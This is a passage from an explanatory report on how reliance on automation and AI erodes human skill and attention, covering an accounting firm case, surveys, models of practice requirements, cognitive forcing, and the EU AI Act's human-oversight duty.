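The accountants then had to relearn the work. They studied old client records and the program's manual, worked backwards from its spreadsheets to see how it calculated its figures, and asked colleagues in other departments about tax law. The managers ran workshops on example cases, and this time they made training compulsory. By mid-2017 the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

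Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe this history as two connected loops. In one, an accountant who relies on the program becomes complacent, pays less attention to the work and loses skill. She then finds the task harder to do herself, which makes the program more attractive. In the other, good results convince managers that all is well, so they don't enforce training, and skills fade further.

The case connects inattention and lack of practice, which most experiments study separately. An accountant who doesn't check a report today is only inattentive, but if she checks none for seven years, she also gets no practice. The case also offers some evidence that losing a skill leads people to rely more on automation. After the change, the accountants pleaded with managers to build the automatic functions into the new system. They may have wanted this because they had lost the skill, but a skilled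 accountant might also have preferred a program to a spreadsheet.

The case fits the models less well in other respects. The accountants handed over most of the task at once in 2008, so there is no evidence that their delegation share rose gradually as their skill fell. Two of them had joined around when the program arrived and had never learned the difficult parts, so some of what the firm lacked in 2015 was due to never-skilling. The skills came back, as they do in Caosun and Aral's model, but the accountants had old records, courses and the supplier's help.

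It is also unclear whether the firm was worse off overall. The program saved time and reduced errors for seven years, and the damage appeared only when managers removed it, which Caosun and Aral's model doesn't account for. The study doesn't quantify these benefits or the harm from the painful recovery that followed. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the accounting manager still considers such software highly beneficial and thinks complacency caught his team off guard.

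The evidence comes from 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the loss of skill themselves. The researchers began after the change and never tested anyone's skill, so they relied on what people remembered. Some of the errors could also have come from a badly planned switch, since even a skilled accountant can miss a step if nobody has told her that the old system performed it. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) appears to describe the same firm, so the two papers count as one case.

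### What people report about themselves

Surveys reach many more people than case studies, but they usually ask people to judge their own abilities. Even questions about how often people practise a skill can mislead. In the simulator, Casner and colleagues' airline pilots had more trouble with navigation than with aircraft control, but a survey that asked only how often they flew by hand would have suggested that aircraft control was their weakness.

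*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI in office and professional work. Participants described 936 tasks they had done with it, and reported whether they had thought critically and how much effort that took. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while people more confident in their own ability reported more. Many said their work had shifted from producing material to checking and combining what the AI produced.

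These answers are about effort, not skill. Someone who thinks less about a task because the AI does it well may be checking as much as she should. Confidence in the AI may make people think less, but people may also be most confident in it on easy tasks, which need less thought anyway. The survey also included only people who already used AI at work, so it missed those who had tried it and given it up, perhaps because they didn't trust it.

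*AI Tools in Society* (Gerlich, 2025) related AI use to critical-thinking scores among 666 people. Those who used AI more scored lower (a correlation of −0.68) and reported leaving more of their thinking to tools. Younger people used AI more and scored lower than older people.

That correlation is suspiciously strong. It implies that someone one standard deviation above the average in AI use scores about 1.4 standard deviations lower than someone one standard deviation below it. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of about that size in people who had not practised a skill for more than a year, but most AI users still do some of their own thinking. The figure is more believable if much of it has other causes. People who dislike hard thinking may turn to AI more, which is reverse causation. Age and education may affect both AI use and the scores. If both measures are self-reported, people who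 see themselves as independent thinkers may also report both less reliance on AI and more careful thought.

The second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues shows how large such a distortion can be. Among people who had access to the AI, there was a gap of 24 percentage points between those who said they hadn't used it and those who had used it mainly for answers. Researchers who surveyed only this group might have attributed the whole gap to the AI, but the randomised comparison found a gap of six points.

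Asking people whether they have lost skill doesn't solve the problem, because they may not know. The pupils in the Turkish trial didn't notice their loss, and the accountants discovered what they had forgotten only when the program was gone. A better survey could follow the same people for several years and give them a short unaided test each time they are surveyed. It would show whether heavier use of AI came before or after the fall in skill, though people would still be choosing how much to use it.

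## Remedies and how well they have been tested

The accounting firm made training compulsory only after clients and the tax office noticed the errors. Other organisations have tried to act earlier, by keeping people in practice or by getting them to check more. Taxes, subsidies and limits on AI's accuracy are still only proposals based on economic models.

### Keeping people in practice

The most direct remedy is to have people do some of the work without the program. Park and colleagues tried this in their simulation, with AI at 90% of its maximum capability. When people had to do one task in five unaided, human capability settled at 0.31 on the model's scale instead of 0.16. With two tasks in five, it settled at 0.53. These figures don't account for the output lost when people practise unaided.

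Caosun and Aral's model can be used to estimate how much output is lost when workers must do some of the work themselves. If the program in their worked case is made strong enough (*α* = 3) that the worker delegates everything, her output starts at 3 and settles at 2 as her skill disappears. If she had to do a fifth of the work herself, her output would be 8% lower at first and 2% lower in the long run, but she would keep a fifth of her skill. Counting only output, the requirement is worthwhile if the program is unavailable more than a sixth of the time. If output during an outage matters ten times as much, as it might in a hospital, the threshold falls to about 2%.

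The clinical records don't show how much practice doctors need to keep their skills. Unaided detection fell in the Polish centres but not at the Japanese hospital, although doctors in both places still did many colonoscopies without AI.

Unaided practice can also harm patients. At the detection rates in the Swedish mammography trial, a clinic that went back to the standard method for a fifth of its reading would find about 28 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. It could avoid this by having radiologists practise on old images with known outcomes.

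Occasionally handing a live task back to the person does the least harm when the person and the program are about equally good at it. Each handover lowers the quality of the work if the program is much better, and can be dangerous if the person is badly out of practice.

Aviation has the longest experience with such rules. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to include more hand-flying in training and ordinary flights. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that in 2016 government auditors found the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots who used automation stayed proficient at flying by hand, and was poorly placed to find out how often they flew by hand. Nobody can tell whether the advice worked without knowing whether pilots followed it.

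Some stricter rules require a minimum amount of recent practice. An American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the past 90 days. A nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter, or complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming. Operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified emergencies. The evidence for such rules is mainly correlational, such as the finding that recent practice predicted how accurately pilots flew a landing approach.

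A milder remedy is to make help less convenient. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked an AI for help more often when requests cost less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. Weaker solvers may have asked more often, so the result doesn't show that raising the cost would have helped people learn more. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) proposes assistance that accounts for its effect on the user's skill, for tasks such as performance driving and surgical training. The guarded tutor in the Turkish school is better evidence that design matters, although it avoided a loss without producing a gain.

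### How much practice is enough?

Li Gan and Eric Gan model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker that sometimes goes out of service. They measure how well reviewers can tell faulty work from sound work by a number called *d*′, whose square adds up across independent sources of evidence:

*d*′² = 0.25 + *K* + *G*.

Here 0.25 is what an untrained person would notice, *K* is the reviewers' trained skill, and *G* is the information from the checker. If reviewers wrongly reject 5% of sound work, the share of errors they catch is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of *d*′ − 1.645. With *K* = 2.46 and *G* = 6.25, *d*′ is about 2.99 and they catch 91% of errors. When the checker fails, *G* is zero, so *d*′ drops to about 1.645 and they catch half.

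Skill fades by 15% per period unless practice or training replaces it. The first units of training are cheap, but each one costs more than the last, so beyond a certain point it is cheaper to build skill through practice on routine work. The organisation foresees these effects, bears the full cost of missed errors and minimises its total expected cost. The table shows what the organisation does after the checker has worked for a long time.

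| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught with the checker | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods into the outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

A better checker leaves less human skill in reserve, because skill adds less while the checker works. Singh and colleagues' model lacks this effect, because in it skill matters to a lone firm only when the program fails.

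If all errors are equally harmful, the organisation with the strong checker is right to keep no routine practice. Over a long run of working periods and outages, it misses 8.8% of errors, while the one with the weak checker misses 15.0%.

A regulator might still require reviewers to catch a minimum share of errors during an outage. Gan and Gan's numbers imply how much routine work the organisation would then have to keep for practice if it used the cheapest mix of practice and training.

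| Errors that reviewers must catch when the checker fails | Practice needed if they may wrongly reject 5% of sound work | Practice needed if they may wrongly reject 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0% |
| 60% | 58% | 0% |
| 75% | 100% | 19% |
| 90% | 100%, plus much more training | 85% |

The required practice is the same whichever checker the organisation has, because the checker contributes nothing during an outage. But the effect of the 50% standard on total cost depends on the checker. With the weak or medium checker, the organisation already keeps enough skill, so the standard adds nothing. With the strong checker, it adds about 15%. The organisation can often meet the standard at lower cost by accepting more false alarms during an outage, if it can tolerate delays to some sound work.

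The table assumes that new practice and training take effect in the next period. If they took four periods, the organisation would need 63% more skill at the start of an outage, because skill would fade by 15% three times before they took effect. The 50% standard would then require 77% practice instead of 31%.

These percentages are illustrative because Gan and Gan chose the parameters rather than estimating them. Their checker is out of service a fifth of the time, in outages that last about eight periods on average. If outages were rarer, an organisation that minimises cost would keep less practice, though the minimum standard would still require the same amount. If a good checker makes expert skill more useful, as some tools do, a better checker could lead the organisation to keep more practice.

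An organisation can measure its reserve by testing reviewers without the checker. A test with 100 faulty and 100 sound items can distinguish reviewers who catch half of errors from those who catch 90%, but it is too small to detect how much reviewers forget in one period. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checker to teams in random order and testing everyone unaided over time. This would also show whether practice falls as the model predicts.

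### Letting people see the program fail

People can keep their skill and still not use it, so other remedies target attention. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the alarm miss faults, while the others only heard that failures might occur.

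The people who had seen the alarm miss faults were less complacent about it and missed fewer faults later. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses and followed wrong ones as often as the others did. With so few participants, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed. Still, the pattern suggests that people learn to distrust the particular function they have seen fail.

This is a partial exception to the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, which would target the errors that Bahner's training did not reduce. A trial could compare doctors trained this way with doctors who only hear a warning, and test both groups again months later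 to see whether any benefit lasts.

Planted errors give reviewers the same experience in their daily work. They also measure what share of errors reviewers catch, but slowly. If 5% of items contain a planted error, a reviewer has to handle 2,000 items to encounter 100 planted errors. They cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. The best sign that they might keep people alert is still the small comparison in *Looks Fine to Me*, where programmers caught more hidden defects right after a visible failure.

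Accountability may help too. In a later experiment by Skitka and colleagues, participants who were told they would have to answer for their overall performance or their accuracy showed less automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey considered the evidence inconclusive. Pay contracts for reviewers are also meant to motivate them to perform well.

### Making people answer first

A person who has already seen the program's answer may find it hard to think of another. "Cognitive forcing" aims to prevent this by delaying the advice or making the person commit to a judgement first. According to the research summary in *AI Watchdog* (2026), Zana Buçinca and colleagues showed in 2021 that these measures reduce overreliance in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. Across five other studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort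 than solving the problem.

Forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* also describes a test in which 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the most likely to accept advice without examining it.

A test with generative AI was more encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a piece of writing. A prompt focused on the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without increasing mental load. Participants found a prompt built around what-if questions more helpful, so choosing between the two by user preference would have meant picking the less effective one.

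The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's labels and corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra work. So a designer who wants better checking should make it easy to overrule the AI, even if she makes it harder to accept its answer without thinking.

These experiments mostly measure whether people follow wrong advice less often, but forcing can also make them reject right advice. If a program is right 95% of the time, a reviewer sees 19 right suggestions for every wrong one. Suppose forcing stops her from accepting 20 of every 100 wrong suggestions. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, forcing does net harm once it also makes her reject more than about one in 100 right suggestions. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, who were usually wrong when they overruled the better AI, would probably have done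 worse if they had been encouraged to disagree more.

People who commit to a full answer before seeing the program's have to do the whole task themselves, so they lose most of the time the program would save. Answering first makes more sense for a random sample of cases, where it also gives them practice, or for cases where the program's output is uncertain.

### Giving the program its own part of the work

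All these remedies keep a person in charge of checking the program. By the late 2010s, some researchers who study how people work with machines had reluctantly concluded that in many cases people shouldn't have that job. They argued that in high-stakes work, a program should either be reliably better than a competent human before it takes over a decision, or be so obviously fallible that people stay alert. Programs in between are the most dangerous, because they work well enough that supervisors stop paying close attention but still make errors that supervisors need to catch.

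If a program is reliably better than people at a task, a nominal human supervisor adds little and may make the results worse. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial published in 2024, in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases. Doctors with a language model scored 76% and doctors without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the doctors without it, so most of its advantage on these cases was lost when a doctor was in charge. Written cases favour the model, however, because somebody has already examined the patient and decided which facts to record.

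The alternative is to split the decision so that the person and the program handle different parts. New Zealand's public accident insurer, which receives about two million claims a year and accepts about 96% of them, designed such a system in 2018. A program accepts straightforward claims and passes the rest to staff, but it can't reject any. Its worst possible error is to accept a claim that staff should have questioned, so no injured person loses money because an employee trusted a wrong refusal.

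The split works only if staff don't have to monitor the program's part while doing their own. Otherwise they are like the people in the 1993 flight simulation, who missed failures because another task competed for their attention. Staff will also lose practice at the simple claims they no longer handle. That loss is acceptable for the same reason it was with long division, as long as the program stays dependable and someone checks a sample of its decisions to confirm this.

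For AI agents, which can take on whole projects, the split between human and automated work may have to change from task to task. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that human involvement should depend on how easily people can verify a result and undo it. They also want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". People would then get fewer and better questions than if they had to approve every action. The proposal depends on agents recognising ambiguity, and on knowing how many agents one person can oversee without tiring, which the paper leaves open.

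### A legal duty to be aware

European law, by contrast, requires human supervisors for many uses of AI. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, people must be able to oversee "high-risk" systems effectively, which includes overriding and stopping them. These people must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page.

None of this applies yet. Under the EU's amending regulation of July 2026, the duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as education and asylum decisions, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

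Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls on the company that provides the system, but much of the bias comes from conditions that only the employer controls, such as workload and motivation. The Act also requires employers to choose competent overseers, but it doesn't say how those people should stay competent once the system does the routine work. The European Parliament had warned in an earlier opinion that people would miss chances to gain experience and refine their skills.

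The duty is also hard to enforce. To prove that an official followed a system out of bias, a regulator would need to know what the official should have decided, and often nobody knows. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards accompanying the Act should at least refer to current research on the bias.

That research gives little reason to expect awareness to change behaviour. Skitka's students followed wrong instructions even though they knew that their aid could be wrong. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, people who were only told that failures might occur missed more faults than the others. Neither experiment tested the specific warnings that providers will write, and a warning about when a system tends to fail could work better than a general one. Regulators could test this before December 2027 by giving the warnings to a random half of the overseers in a few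 agencies and planting errors in the work of both halves.

A law could instead require evidence that people can do the job. Gan and Gan suggest adapting the rules for reactor operators to require a minimum amount of unaided checking, regular unaided tests, and supervised work for anyone who falls short. Such a rule would be expensive, and a uniform minimum would waste money wherever an organisation has another way to cope without the program. For example, an office that can safely postpone its decisions until the program is working again needs little or no reserve of skill. An aircraft crew in flight can't postpone its decisions, so it has to rely on the skill it already has.
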